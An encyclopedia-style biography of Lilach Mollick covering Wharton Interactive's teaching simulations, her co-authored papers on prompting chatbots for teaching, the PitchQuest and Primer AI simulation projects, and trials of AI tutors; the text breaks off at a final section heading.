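# Lilach Mollick: career and work on teaching with generative AI

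## Education and work at Wharton Interactive

Lilach Mollick is an education specialist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. She works on how people learn by practising in games and simulations and, since the arrival of ChatGPT, on how teachers and students can use AI chatbots. Her best-known writing is a series of papers on using chatbots in education, nearly all written with her husband, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies innovation and entrepreneurship. She later co-founded Wharton's Generative AI Labs.

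Those chatbots use large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and write replies to what a user types. *Instructors as Innovators* (Mollick and Mollick, 2024) offers teachers a set of prompts, the written instructions a person gives to such a model, to adapt for their own classes. *AI Agents and Education* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2024) lists hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, among the drawbacks of teaching with these systems. Lilach Mollick's earlier work at Wharton did not use these models, and people wrote in advance everything that the characters in the games could say.

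Wharton Interactive's staff biography, *Lilach Mollick*, lists a doctorate in education and a Master of Science in professional writing from New York University (NYU), but doesn't make clear whether NYU awarded both. The public record doesn't include her dissertation title or any job she held before Wharton. Her degrees fit her later work, since the courses she helped make combined lessons with fiction.

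### The group and its games

Wharton Interactive was the group within the school that built teaching games and simulations. In a teaching simulation, students practise a skill in an invented situation where mistakes have minor consequences. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, Ethan Mollick compared a teaching simulation to a flight simulator, in which pilots can crash many times before they fly a real plane.

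Ethan Mollick and Sarah Toms founded Wharton Interactive in 2018, according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton. Toms had run Wharton's Learning Lab, which makes simulations for the school's courses, and the two had been building simulations together for some years. They disliked the usual kind, in which, as Toms described it in the Edtech Insiders podcast interview *Alternate Reality Gaming in Education with Sarah Toms of Wharton Interactive*, students typed budgets into "a glorified calculator", pressed submit and found themselves in year two. She and Ethan Mollick wanted students' decisions to involve people and have consequences. They also wanted to reach learners who would never attend Wharton, and priced their certificate courses at $450.

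They built the Alternate Reality Course, a game that players work through using imitation email, chat and other office tools over a few hours to several weeks. In BlueSky Ventures, a free game for one player that takes 60 to 90 minutes, the player assesses startups for a panicking investor who needs help with a presentation to his partners. In the Saturn Parable, teams learn about leadership while flying a commercial mission to one of Saturn's moons in 2087. In another course, players analysed the anonymised records of 503,137 real customers of the invitation company Evite, a figure from Wharton Magazine's *Level Up Your Learning*.

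Wharton Interactive's staff page *Ethan Mollick* listed him as Co-Founder and Faculty Director. Lilach Mollick was Director of Pedagogy, but it is uncertain when she took that title. A 2019 conference presentation, Toms's *Alternate Reality Courses*, lists her on the team under "Academic Content", which may have described her job rather than been her title. She was Director of Pedagogy by March 2024, when the education conference SXSW EDU listed her under that title on its speaker page *Lilach Mollick*.

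Pedagogy here means the part of a game's design that concerns how it teaches. Her Wharton Interactive biography describes the job only in general terms, as developing teaching strategies and helping to make games and other classroom tools. Toms's account of the group's method is more concrete. Before anyone invented a world or a character, she told Edtech Insiders, the team sat down with the professors whose subject it was and settled three kinds of objective:

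- Learning objectives are skills that students will take away, such as judging who has the stronger position in a negotiation.
- Practice objectives are experiences that students should go through once in the game, so that they recognise them later. Reading a startup's legal agreements is one.
- Thinking objectives are habits of mind that carry over to other subjects, such as seeing a dispute from several sides.

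Toms also named findings about learning that the designers tried to build in: students need to know what they do and don't understand, new material has to connect with old, and some struggle helps. Another was the value of deliberate practice, the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for repeated work on a skill with feedback. She said this expertise came from staff with doctorates, some in education, who worked alongside fiction writers, game designers and programmers. She did not name them, but a Director of Pedagogy would direct this work.

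Lilach Mollick is harder to connect with particular games because the credits link her to the group's output as a whole. Her husband's author page, Wharton Interactive's *Ethan Mollick*, credits him with the Saturn Parable, the Startup Game and several others. Drake writes in *How an Online Expedition to Saturn Builds Better Leaders* that he led the design of the Saturn Parable with unnamed collaborators. Lilach Mollick may well have been one of those collaborators, since she was on the team in 2019, when Toms was presenting the game at conferences.

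She also describes the work as a group effort. In *AI Hype and Reality in Education with Ethan and Lilach Mollick*, she told Sarlin and Kornell in 2024 that "we" had spent many years at Wharton building games for skills that are hard to practise, such as pitching to an investor, negotiating, valuing mortgages and interviewing. Three of those four are exercises in the Entrepreneurship Game, one of the group's largest productions, so it is a reasonable place to look for her team's ideas, though this doesn't establish which parts were hers.

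### The learning loop in the Entrepreneurship Game

The team's basic design, which it called the learning loop, has five steps: instruction, story, practice, feedback and reflection. Mollick and colleagues presented it in 2024 as the core of their approach. Toms had already described much the same cycle, without AI, on the podcast.

In the Entrepreneurship Game, each team of students plays the founders of a startup. The game takes 12 to 18 hours, according to Wharton Interactive's page for teachers, *Give students the experience of running a high growth startup*. Students spend about half of that time in live sessions with their team and half preparing and reviewing on their own. Wharton Interactive also sold what appears to be the same game to individuals as a course called Entrepreneurship Strategy, and Toms explained the plot when talking about that course.

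The loop starts with a video lesson in which an expert explains a topic, such as equity agreements between founders or cash flow. Students watch it between the live sessions to prepare for the next decision. They could then question a "mentor" in the game, but only by choosing from a short list of prewritten questions.

The game's story begins when a company is eight months old. Its founder has invented a device that scans food and shows its calories and nutrients. She wants to stay in her laboratory and needs people with business sense to find the first customers. The story skips coming up with an idea because, Toms said, problems in the founding team cause more than 60 percent of venture failures.

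Students then practise what the lesson covered. They test prices, pitch to investors, negotiate and hire staff, and each choice affects what happens next. Drake's *High School Students Experience the Wharton Entrepreneurship Game* describes 25 teenagers in Bakersfield, California, who began playing in February 2023 in five teams of five. One of them, a 15-year-old whose team had made her chief executive, recalled that her team and another would hire different candidates, and their companies would then develop differently. Other students complained to their teacher, Angel Cottrell, about the stress of having to answer emails that kept arriving. Students who are stuck can ask the game's characters for more help, and stronger students can take on extra challenges.

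Students received feedback after every major decision. They learned what had gone well and what to work on, and could go back and try again. A weak result on one topic could also lead to another round on it. This felt personal to students, but it was automatic. The software recorded which option a student had picked and returned the comment the designers had attached to it.

The teacher matters most in the last step, reflection. The software gives the teacher a report on the students' decisions. In the class discussion afterwards, which the group called a debrief, students describe what happened, consider what they might have done differently and connect it to the ideas of the course. Wharton Interactive's *How to use simulations in your course* recommends the debrief to teachers as the way to connect the game to real life. The group also supplied notes for the debrief, but they were the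 same for every class.

### Use and results

According to Mollick and colleagues, students had played the team's simulations more than 100,000 times by 2024. The figure covers about ten years of work, including some from before Wharton Interactive existed. It includes repeat plays, and Toms said that many players came back for a second run to see the branches they had missed, so the number of students must be lower.

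There is less evidence of learning than of wide use. Ethan Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that early studies had found a gain of a full standard deviation in learning over control groups. That would be a very large gain, enough to lift an average student above roughly 84 percent of those who had not played if scores followed a bell curve. He did not identify the studies, and he said that the research was at an early stage. In the same interview, Toms described a small study in which a research assistant watched classroom videos and noted who raised a hand. Whether students spoke up in class had no correlation with how much they took part in the game, which suggests that the game engaged quiet students too.

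In slides from 2019, Toms reported that players rated the entrepreneurship simulation 4.73 out of 5 for being engaging and 4.8 for teaching something they couldn't learn in class. Those ratings are opinions, and students can enjoy a course without learning much from it. The Bakersfield class did very well, but Cottrell attributed this partly to her students having already taken at least a year of entrepreneurship classes. There is better evidence for simulations in general, and Mollick and colleagues base their argument on that wider research.

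### Why the games took months or years to build

A scripted character can only give replies that somebody has written. If a student can ask an investor one of four questions, a writer has to produce four answers, and each must suit whatever the student did earlier. Branching adds much more writing. Ten decisions with two options each would lead to 1,024 endings if the paths never rejoined, and each would need its own scenes and feedback. Designers therefore kept the branches few and decided in advance which choices to allow. Even so, the Entrepreneurship Strategy course ran to 164,369 words, according to Wharton Magazine, about the length of a long novel.

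Mollick and colleagues write that building one of these simulations required game designers, programmers, instructional designers, subject experts and writers of interactive fiction. No standard software existed for the purpose, so teams had to pay for custom programs and then pay again to adapt them for a different class or audience. Mollick and colleagues add that, even with considerable resources, a simulation often took months or years to build and was hard to change afterwards.

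In 2019 Toms gave figures for the cost and development time of simulations. A simple one of under half an hour cost $25,000 and took one to three months to make. One of up to 90 minutes cost $200,000 and took six months to a year. One lasting a day or more cost at least $400,000 and took at least two years. She was arguing for a shared platform that would bring these costs down, so she had some reason to choose high figures. But the 2024 paper, which looks back on what the team had built by then, still gives development times of months or years, and a platform could not write the dialogue.

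Lilach Mollick told Sarlin and Kornell that building the games had been a "very manual painstaking process" from which the team had learned a great deal. The team had always wanted games that adapted closely to each student, but the technology of the time limited how far they could do so. Students could not ask questions that the writers had not foreseen.

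## Papers on teaching with chatbots, 2022 to 2024

In the last week of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could answer questions that no writer had foreseen. Lilach and Ethan Mollick dated their first paper about it 12 December and wrote three more over the next sixteen months. The papers move from students correcting the chatbot's work in the first to teachers writing their own tutors and simulations in the last.

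### Assignments that use the chatbot's mistakes

Much of the early reaction to chatbots in education was worry about cheating and unreliable answers. In *New Modes of Learning Enabled by AI Chatbots*, Mollick and Mollick (2022) used the unreliable answers as an exercise to address three common problems. Students often struggle with transfer, or applying what they learned in class to a new situation. For example, they can compare percentages in a maths lesson but not on a food label. They believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. They also mistake following a teacher's explanation for having learned the material.

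In the transfer assignment, the student asks ChatGPT to illustrate a concept in three different scenes, then ranks them by accuracy and explains the ranking. The paper's example is the Abilene paradox, in which a group settles on a plan that most of its members privately don't want. ChatGPT wrote a story about aliens who argue over where to land and end up hovering for hours. The story ends with a correct definition of the paradox. But the aliens disagree openly and never decide anything, so the story doesn't fit the definition, and a student who can explain why has understood the concept.

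In another assignment, the student acts as the teacher and keeps telling ChatGPT how to improve an essay, then hands in the first draft, every suggestion and the final version. In a third, ChatGPT lists the steps of a process, such as earning a PhD, and the student adds what is missing and removes what is wrong.

The authors say that all of this requires students who already know the subject fairly well. It also relies on errors that students can find, and better models make fewer of them. The authors partly allowed for this by asking students who find nothing wrong with the three scenes to pick one and show how it demonstrates every part of the concept, which is still a good exercise when the chatbot is right.

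### Help with preparing lessons

Mollick and Mollick (2023), in *Using AI to Implement Effective Teaching Strategies in Classrooms*, turned from students to teachers. The paper, dated 16 March 2023, covers five techniques that have research behind them but take more time than most teachers have:

- giving many varied examples of an idea, so that students don't fix on the details of one
- explaining it in several ways, with analogies
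- setting frequent quizzes that count for little, because recalling something helps people remember it
- asking the class what it found important and what confused it
- distributed practice, which means returning to old topics over weeks and months.

Each technique comes with prompts. For quizzes, the teacher answers questions about what to test and for which audience, and the model writes multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong answers and an answer key. To find out what confused a class, the teacher pastes in all the students' comments, and the model lists three points they found important and three they didn't understand. For distributed practice, the teacher supplies the syllabus on request, and the model writes three quizzes that mix old and new topics and suggests when to use each.

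The authors thought AI could be a "force multiplier" for teachers if they checked its output before students saw it. An AI-written example can be subtly wrong and teach the wrong lesson. The research they cite supports the teaching techniques, but it was still unknown whether a quiz from ChatGPT works as well as a teacher's.

### Seven roles for a chatbot

The third paper, *Assigning AI* (Mollick and Mollick, 11 June 2023), describes seven roles a chatbot could play when students talk to it themselves, and gives sample prompts for six of them.

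| Role | What the chatbot does | Benefit for learning | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Gives feedback on a student's work | Frequent feedback improves results, even if students don't take all of it | Students may accept mistaken feedback without checking it |
| Tutor | Teaches a topic directly | Instruction that adapts to one student is very effective | The model knows some subjects poorly and may hallucinate |
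| Coach | Gets students to think about their own learning and plans | Reflection and self-regulation improve results | Its tone may not suit the student, and its advice may be wrong |
| Teammate | Helps a group work together | It offers other viewpoints and helps the team function | It makes errors and may clash with members of the team |
| Student | Receives explanations from the student | Teaching others is a powerful way to learn | It may invent things or argue, which spoils the exercise |
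| Simulator | Runs a scenario for practice | Applying knowledge helps transfer | The scenario may have the wrong degree of realism |
| Tool | Carries out tasks | Students get more done in the same time | Students may hand over the thinking as well as the work |

In most of these roles, the prompt leaves the thinking to the student. One of the coaching prompts runs a "premortem", in which students imagine that their team project has already failed and list the reasons. The prompt forbids the model to suggest how the project failed. The tool role is the exception, with only one paragraph and no prompt, although the authors call it in many ways the most exciting use of AI.

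Few models could follow these prompts in 2023. According to the authors' chart, the tutor role worked on GPT-4 and on Microsoft's Bing, which ran GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5, Claude or Google's Bard. Only the student role worked on all five, and the authors thought hallucinations mattered least in that role. They described all seven uses as "largely untested".

### Teachers as tool-builders

In *Instructors as Innovators*, dated 21 April 2024, Mollick and Mollick argue that teachers can now build educational software themselves, because they can program a language model by writing instructions in ordinary language. Teachers already know how to give directions, split a task into steps, judge how much somebody has understood and adjust. They also know their own students and can see whether an exercise helps them. Mollick and Mollick would rather have teachers make such tools by choice than have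 institutions impose ready-made ones.

In their negotiation exercise, the chatbot asks how experienced the student is, offers three scenarios and plays the other side. After six turns it pushes for a decision, then names one thing the student did well and one to improve. With a class discussion afterwards, a prompt a few pages long covers most of the learning loop from the Wharton games. The team later developed the idea further in the simulation PitchQuest. In other exercises, the student helps Hamlet set goals, teaches a topic to a sceptical beginner played by the chatbot, or writes a business case with it.

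A prompt can also go wrong in ways that a script can't, so the authors ask teachers to run nine checks before a class uses one. The first four are whether the prompt takes the student through the intended process, whether it does so every time, whether the model carries out each step, and whether it keeps to the process in a long conversation. Teachers also test what happens if the student argues or refuses to answer, and what happens if the student just asks for the solution. The last three checks are whether the exercise suits both strong and struggling students, whether the feedback at the end is good, and whether the prompt still works on a different model. Teachers usually fix problems by adding a constraint, a reminder or more information about the subject.

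Writing a prompt is quick, but testing whether it works for thirty different students is a lot of work for people the authors had described a year earlier as overworked.

The paper offers blueprints, which are prompts that produce other prompts, for teachers who lack the time or experience to write their own. The tutor blueprint has the model interview the teacher, one question at a time, about a topic the teacher knows well, its key elements and the points where learners get stuck. The model then writes a tutor prompt from the answers and tells the teacher to treat it as a draft and test it. In the authors' example, the result was a tutor for startup pitching. The blueprint forbids mentioning learning styles, which the authors call an educational myth that models tend to repeat. A second blueprint creates teaching assistants for repeated jobs, such as turning recorded lectures into summaries.

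### The tutor prompt, instruction by instruction

The full tutor prompt in *Instructors as Innovators* turns research on human tutors into instructions for a model. According to the studies the paper cites, good tutors find out what a student knows, work in small steps and get the student to do much of the talking. They also give less help as the student improves, which is called scaffolding.

The prompt starts with a goal: help the student understand a topic of their choice, and make them construct their own knowledge through open questions, hints and examples. This follows from the finding that students learn from tutoring largely by producing explanations themselves. Next comes a persona, a role for the model to play. Here it is an upbeat, practical tutor with high expectations who believes that the student can improve. The authors cite no study for this, but it presumably serves motivation,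 which they had called necessary for learning in *Assigning AI*. (Lilach Mollick and her colleagues later ran experiments on prompting advice of this sort.)

The model then introduces itself and asks what the student wants to learn and why, what level they are at, and what they already know. The answers set a goal and establish what later explanations can build on, so the model may not start explaining until it has all of them. It also has to ask one question at a time and wait for each answer, which keeps the session a dialogue. The prompt repeats this rule several times, probably because models kept breaking it, as the authors had noticed in 2023.

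Before teaching, the model has to look up the topic and plan the session step by step. These instructions are mainly meant to improve accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors recommend a search to remedy misconceptions and step-by-step work to remedy faulty reasoning.

During the lesson the model breaks the topic into smaller pieces so that beginners aren't overwhelmed. It gives explanations, examples and analogies, and adjusts them to the student's level as the conversation goes on. Varied examples help students see the principle behind the details. The model asks leading questions, offers hints when needed and tries to end its replies with a question, so that the student has to keep producing ideas. It must not give the answer, even when the student asks for it. This scaffolding gives students enough help to continue but still leaves them to do the work. The model is also instructed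 to keep to the learning goal.

The prompt also forbids the model to ask whether the student understands. Beginners often can't tell whether they do, which is another example of the illusion of explanatory depth. Instead, the student has to explain the concept in their own words, state its underlying principles, connect an example to it, and apply it to a new problem, which tests transfer. The model should close the session only when the student has shown understanding through tasks like these.

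An earlier version in *Assigning AI* already told the chatbot to withhold answers and ask for explanations in the student's own words. The 2024 version added the search, the new problem and the ban on asking "do you understand?". The authors found that GPT-4 led the lesson as intended, but Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini still sometimes asked the banned question, so the authors supplied a more emphatic rule for teachers to add to the prompt.

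### Risks the authors name

The most direct risk to learning is that students let the AI do the work. In 2023 the authors warned that students might use it as a "crutch", and in 2024 they warned that dependency could lead to learning loss. They suggest having students hand in the whole conversation with a written reflection, and discussing it in class. This makes it easier to see whether the student did the thinking, although students can also ask a chatbot to write the reflection.

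Hallucination is most serious in tutoring, since someone who needs a tutor may know too little to notice an error. *Assigning AI* tells teachers to test an AI tutor on the exact topic and to consider not using it there if it keeps making things up. Models can also pick up bias from the text and human feedback used to train them, and people may miss it because the answer seems to come from an objective machine. The paper warns that companies may train later models on what students type, so students should share only what they are comfortable sharing. It also tells teachers to let students opt out.

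That paper set aside the ethics of how companies train their models, which *Instructors as Innovators* addresses briefly. The authors write that training may violate copyright and that part of it often relies on low-paid workers in precarious conditions. They leave it to teachers and their institutions to decide how to respond, and ask that students learn about these issues somewhere in their education.

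Access was also unequal, because the 2024 prompts needed a model as capable as GPT-4 and only Microsoft then offered one for free. The authors urged other companies to offer free access for education too.

### Trials of AI tutors

The authors call their exercises demonstrations of what is possible, "not a final, tested solution", and ask for rigorous experiments on what helps students learn. Other researchers have since run such experiments.

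In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a journal published in 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the rule against giving answers. Their trial involved 839 high school students in Turkey who were practising maths. The researchers randomly assigned groups of students to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version called GPT Tutor, or no AI. GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. All the students then took an exam without AI.

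During practice, scores rose by 48 percent with the ordinary chatbot and by 127 percent with GPT Tutor, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. On the exam, however, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. A review of such experiments, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), puts that loss at 0.19 standard deviations and the GPT Tutor group's at a negligible 0.01. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, the same word the Mollicks had used.

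GPT Tutor therefore prevented the harm, but its students did no better on their own than students who had practised without AI, despite much higher practice scores. Like the Mollicks' tutor, it holds back answers, and because it also uses teachers' knowledge, it is even closer to a tutor made with the blueprint. But the Turkish students were practising maths for a course, while the Mollicks' general prompt lets students choose a topic and has the tutor continue until they can explain or apply it. The trial supports the Mollicks' rule about holding back answers, but doesn't show whether the rest of their prompt would improve learning.

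Kestin and colleagues compared a carefully designed AI tutor with active-learning classes in a 2025 trial where undergraduate physics students tried both. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that students learned more from the tutor, at least when tested straight away.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest test of the broader argument that teachers should design the tools. The trial included 42 instructors and 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors proposed their own AI tools. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term, and compared each class's exam scores with its scores from earlier years.

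Learning rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student above roughly 60 to 63 percent of the comparison group. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.02 to 0.51 and 0.06 to 0.59. Engagement and course ratings didn't detectably change. The learning result is more convincing than the practice scores in Turkey because it comes from supervised exams without AI. The researchers decided to exclude classes with less secure exams only after the trial had begun, but that was reasonable because AI help would have inflated the scores.

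Many of the tools were kinds the Mollicks had described. Tutors were used in 18 classes, coaches that questioned students in 19, simulations in 8 and role-play in 8. Most classes combined several kinds, and the trial was too small to show which worked. The instructors also had more help than a paper of prompts can give, including regular video meetings, sample instructions and a platform developed with Google. Some still struggled. One never released a tool because its answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. Another kept rewriting a prompt, but the chatbot still answered the discussion questions. The trial is good evidence for letting teachers design AI tools when they have technical support, but it doesn't show whether the Mollicks' own prompts work.

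### How the papers reached teachers

University teaching centres spread the papers quickly. Washington and Lee University's *5 Text Prompts for ChatGPT that Professors Need to Try!* (2023) appeared four days after the date on the March paper and gave just the prompts, for professors with no time to read the paper. McMaster University's *Spotlight on SOTL* summarised the same paper for its teachers, and MIT Teaching + Learning Lab's *Teaching & Learning with ChatGPT* recommended the assignments from December 2022. These pages show that people who advise teachers found the work useful, but not how many teachers tried it.

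The Mollicks also wrote for instructors outside their research papers. Western Michigan University's *Using AI in the Classroom* lists their 2023 Harvard Business Publishing article on using ChatGPT as a teaching assistant to lighten a teacher's workload. Ethan Mollick presented the five techniques in *Using AI to make teaching easier & more impactful*, published in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. AI companies also began giving teachers prompts, and OpenAI's guide *Teaching with AI*, released in August 2023, included some starter prompts. Lilach Mollick also spoke to educators about teaching with AI at SXSW EDU in 2024 and in her podcast interview with Sarlin and Kornell.

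## The Generative AI Labs and the move to AI simulations

Lilach Mollick was still Director of Pedagogy at Wharton Interactive when she spoke at SXSW EDU in March 2024. By June she and Ethan Mollick were co-directors of a new group, the Generative AI Lab at Wharton, which soon became the Generative AI Labs. The team there began replacing the scripted characters in its games with AI characters.

### The Labs and her role in them

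The exact founding date of the Generative AI Lab at Wharton is unclear, but by June 2024 it had a staff page and had described its first simulation in a paper. Its stated mission is to combine research with building prototypes to create uses of AI "that will change how we work and learn". On its home page, the two directors said that a key way to guide the development of AI was "by example", which they hoped to do by building good applications themselves.

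Wharton Generative AI Labs planned work for business as well as education. In January 2025 the university's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025), listed three upcoming projects: AI advisers for entrepreneurs and managers, research on how to restructure organisations around AI, and Primer, a platform for teachers. The Labs also planned to write and test prompts for both fields. By December 2026 they had added a studio where students build and revise their own AI prototypes.

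It is unclear what became of Wharton Interactive. It had planned to build AI-powered simulations for tutoring, coaching and role-play, and the Labs took up that work. They say their team has designed simulations at Wharton for over a decade, so at least some of Wharton Interactive's staff probably moved to the Labs.

Wharton Generative AI Labs' *About Us* page still listed Lilach Mollick as co-director in April 2025. By January 2026, the Labs listed her as a senior fellow and Ethan Mollick as faculty director. The Labs gave no public reason for the change. Laura Zarrow, the executive director, had already held that post while both Mollicks were co-directors. The July 2026 version of the page has the same titles and calls Lilach Mollick a co-founder.

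Other Wharton pages still list Ethan Mollick as co-director, including his faculty profile as of August 2026 and a podcast page published that November, Knowledge at Wharton's *Coexisting With AI at Work and Beyond* (2026). These descriptions are probably out of date. Lilach Mollick continued to work on simulations after becoming a senior fellow, and is the second author of the Labs' November 2026 paper on Primer.

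### PitchQuest and its five agents

In PitchQuest, students practise pitching a startup to a venture capitalist. It uses five AI agents, each a separate instance of GPT-4 with its own goal and instructions. Mollick and colleagues described the prototype in *AI Agents and Education* in June 2024 and mentioned a second one, for training schoolteachers.

| Agent | What it receives | What it does | Who gets the result |
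|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | The student's hobby and an outline of a good pitch | Answers questions and gives hints | Student |
| Investor | A character description and a list of what a pitch should contain | Listens to the pitch and asks about anything missing | Student |
| Evaluator | The transcript of the pitch | Gives advice and a grade | Student |
| Progress | The same transcript | Names one strength and one weakness | Teacher and class insights agent |
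| Class insights | The progress agent's summaries for the whole class | Names shared strengths and weaknesses, and what to discuss in class | Teacher |

The agents replaced much of what the team used to write by hand. In the older games, students picked their questions for the mentor from a list, but they can ask PitchQuest's mentor anything about pitching. The investor can respond to products the designers hadn't thought of, and feedback depends on what a student said rather than which option they picked. Teachers also get advice for the class discussion based on how their students did.

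People still made the video lesson, two feedback videos and a closing document for students to keep. The paper also proposes a "game master" agent that would replace branching plots by changing the story in response to students' actions. PitchQuest has no game master and has little need for one, because its story is a single meeting.

### One student's pitch

A student starts by reading how the simulation uses AI and which data go to OpenAI. The student then fills out a short survey about their hobbies and watches a video on what makes a pitch persuasive. This is the instruction step of the team's learning loop, and the mentor agent extends it.

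The mentor's prompt tells it to connect pitching to the student's hobby where that makes sense, but no more than once and never in its first answer. The mentor may give hints and examples but must refuse to write the pitch. After three questions it stops answering and sends the student to practise.

The student then chooses one of three investors and a ready-made business idea or one of their own. In the paper's sample conversation, the investor is Anna Ito, whose prompt makes her friendly but technically demanding. The student pitches DragoRealm AR, an augmented-reality app in which users raise and train dragons that seem to fly around their surroundings. Ito calls the concept fascinating, then asks who the target audience is and what need the app meets that existing apps don't.

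The student sees only that reply, but GPT-4 also produced three hidden notes with it:

- The feedback note said that the description was vivid but didn't identify the audience or explain how the app differed from its competitors.
- The grade was a C.
- The plan was to get the student to say who the app was for and which unmet need it addressed.

Before the student had said anything, the grade was "Incomplete" and the plan listed six things to cover: the audience, their need, the product's name, its category, its main benefit and its advantage over competitors. The notes give the model a running assessment to use in its next reply, so it doesn't have to infer from the conversation alone what the student still hasn't covered.

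Ordinary software manages the exchange. It separates the notes from the dialogue, checks that GPT-4 has supplied every part and tries again if one is missing. After nine messages from the student, it adds an instruction to start closing the conversation. The investor can reply at most twelve times.

The evaluator agent then reads the transcript and comments on the opening, the problem, the proposed solution and whether the pitch improved during the conversation. Its grade determines which of the two feedback videos the student sees. A human expert says in one that the student did well and in the other that more practice may help.

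Meanwhile, the progress agent summarizes the transcript in two sentences for the teacher. For the dragon app, the summary might note the vivid description and the missing audience. The agent can also suggest which students to call on in class, such as one who told a good story about their product.

The class insights agent reads these pairs of sentences and identifies three strengths and three weaknesses across the class. Mollick and colleagues split the job between two agents because GPT-4 couldn't process every student's transcript at once. The split loses detail, because if half the class ignored competitors but each of those students had a worse problem, the summaries might never mention competitors. Teachers can check by reading every full conversation, but that takes the time the summaries are supposed to save.

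### Limits of the prototype

According to Mollick and colleagues, GPT-4 could lose track of the story, contradict itself in a long conversation, show bias or turn a character into a caricature. It could also confidently give wrong advice. Because its replies vary, two students might have very different experiences, so the method is a poor choice for narrow lessons that need a tight script.

GPT-4 played pitches and negotiations well but had trouble with difficult conversations, conflict and ethical dilemmas. This was a serious weakness, because people would especially want to rehearse those situations where mistakes have few consequences. Even the pitch was gentler than many real ones. The designers made the investors friendly because they assumed most players would be beginners, and left tougher characters for later.

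The team addressed problems mainly by adding more context, examples and constraints to the prompts, and then testing. Testers try to provoke harmful or biased replies, run each agent many times, play both strong and struggling students, and check that information passes correctly from one agent to the next. The paper advises them to consider abandoning the approach if they can't fix a harmful result.

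PitchQuest also labels everything the characters say as AI-generated, even though this may make the story less absorbing. Its tips for students include a warning not to take the investor's opinion of their idea too seriously, since the AI has no intuition about whether a business will succeed.

The paper describes a prototype and doesn't measure learning. Mollick and colleagues wrote that an evaluation was under way and that researchers needed to compare AI simulations with other ways of teaching. The Labs' list of papers, *Research and Insights*, includes no later study of PitchQuest. Most of the Labs' later papers were experiments on how language models respond to prompts.

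### Primer

PitchQuest teaches one skill, and specialists had to design it. Primer is meant to let any teacher make a simulation by talking to an AI system. In April 2025, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Primer* page described a planned tool that would make both simulations and tutors, with one agent to write the code and another to play through the result and find improvements. The version that the Labs released in November 2026 makes only simulations, builds them from two templates, and has no separate agent to play-test them.

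Mollick, Mollick and colleagues (2026) describe the released system in *Primer*. The Bezos and Walton family foundations and the Schusterman family's philanthropic organisation funded it. The authors designed its structure without AI, but used AI to help with the code, the prompts and writing the paper. They released the code and prompts as open source.

Primer resembles the blueprints in *Instructors as Innovators*, which interview a teacher and then write a prompt. It also starts with an interview, but produces a whole simulation:

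1. The intake agent asks the teacher about the lesson, one question at a time. It covers what students already know, what they usually get wrong and how the teacher judges their work. The teacher can speak or type, and can upload lesson plans. The agent then compares three possible scenarios and proposes one.
2. The design agent writes a plan with learning objectives, a story and criteria for feedback. The teacher can ask for changes, and Primer builds nothing until the teacher approves the plan.
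3. The "casting director" agent writes the prompts for the characters that students will meet.
4. Two more agents create the pictures, assemble the simulation and check it.

Students meet a mentor, practise with a second character and then get feedback from a coach. In the roleplay template, they must achieve a goal, such as persuading the character or negotiating with them. In the teachback template, they explain an idea to a character who doesn't understand it, much as in the student role from *Assigning AI*. Primer adjusts the difficulty of the practice based on what the student showed the mentor, and the coach can refer to particular moments in the practice conversation.

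Mollick and colleagues use these elaborate handovers because they still found models "not pedagogically reliable on their own" more than two years after PitchQuest, although the models had become much more capable of sustaining a simulation. A model may be able to explain why students should struggle a little but still help them too soon. The team expects better models to make some of the separate agents unnecessary, but thinks teachers will still need to set the goals and approve the plan.

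### Trying Primer with teachers

Between February and June 2026, the team tested Primer with teachers from public and private schools in individual two-hour video calls. In each call, the teacher created a simulation and then played it as a student would. Scripted simulations used to take months or years to create, but the Entrepreneurship Game, for example, has many characters and decisions, while practice in Primer is one conversation with one character.

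The calls exposed many faults. Primer misheard people, lost information between agents, wrote plans that were too long and sometimes drifted from the lesson. When teachers paused to think, it took the pause as the end of their answer and began talking, so the team made it wait longer. All the unticked steps on an on-screen checklist confused teachers, so the team removed the checklist and had Primer announce its progress aloud.

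Teachers also praised Primer. One said that its questions "were questions I would ask". Another had given it plenty of notes and was pleased that it dropped whatever didn't serve the goal. These comments suggest that the interview can capture what a teacher wants, but the paper doesn't report how many teachers took part, and no students did. The authors state that the sessions don't establish whether Primer helps anyone learn. The trial by Li and colleagues doesn't establish this either, because it couldn't show which kinds of tool worked.

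Grading is harder than in a scripted game, where designers can inspect every path. A Primer character may press one student for evidence and never ask another for any. The coach might then mark the second student down for a skill they had no chance to show. Mollick and colleagues suggest that a future version record which of the teacher's goals came up in each conversation.

They also want simulations that continue over a whole course, with investors who remember a student's earlier pitches, and controls that let a teacher change a scene while a student is playing. For now, Wharton Generative AI Labs' *The Primer Project* calls the system an "experimental prototype". The Labs have not reviewed it for compliance with US student-privacy laws, leaving that review to any school that wants to use it.

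## Experiments on prompting and on teamwork with AI

The prompts in PitchQuest, Primer and the classroom papers rely on assumptions about what makes a language model answer well. In March 2025, Lilach Mollick and her colleagues at the Labs began testing some common assumptions of this kind in a series called the Prompting Science Reports. Her main co-authors were Ethan Mollick, Lennart Meincke, a principal investigator at the Labs, and Dan Shapiro, a senior fellow there. She also worked with ten co-authors on a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G), which compared people working alone or with a colleague, with or without AI.

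### One question, 100 attempts

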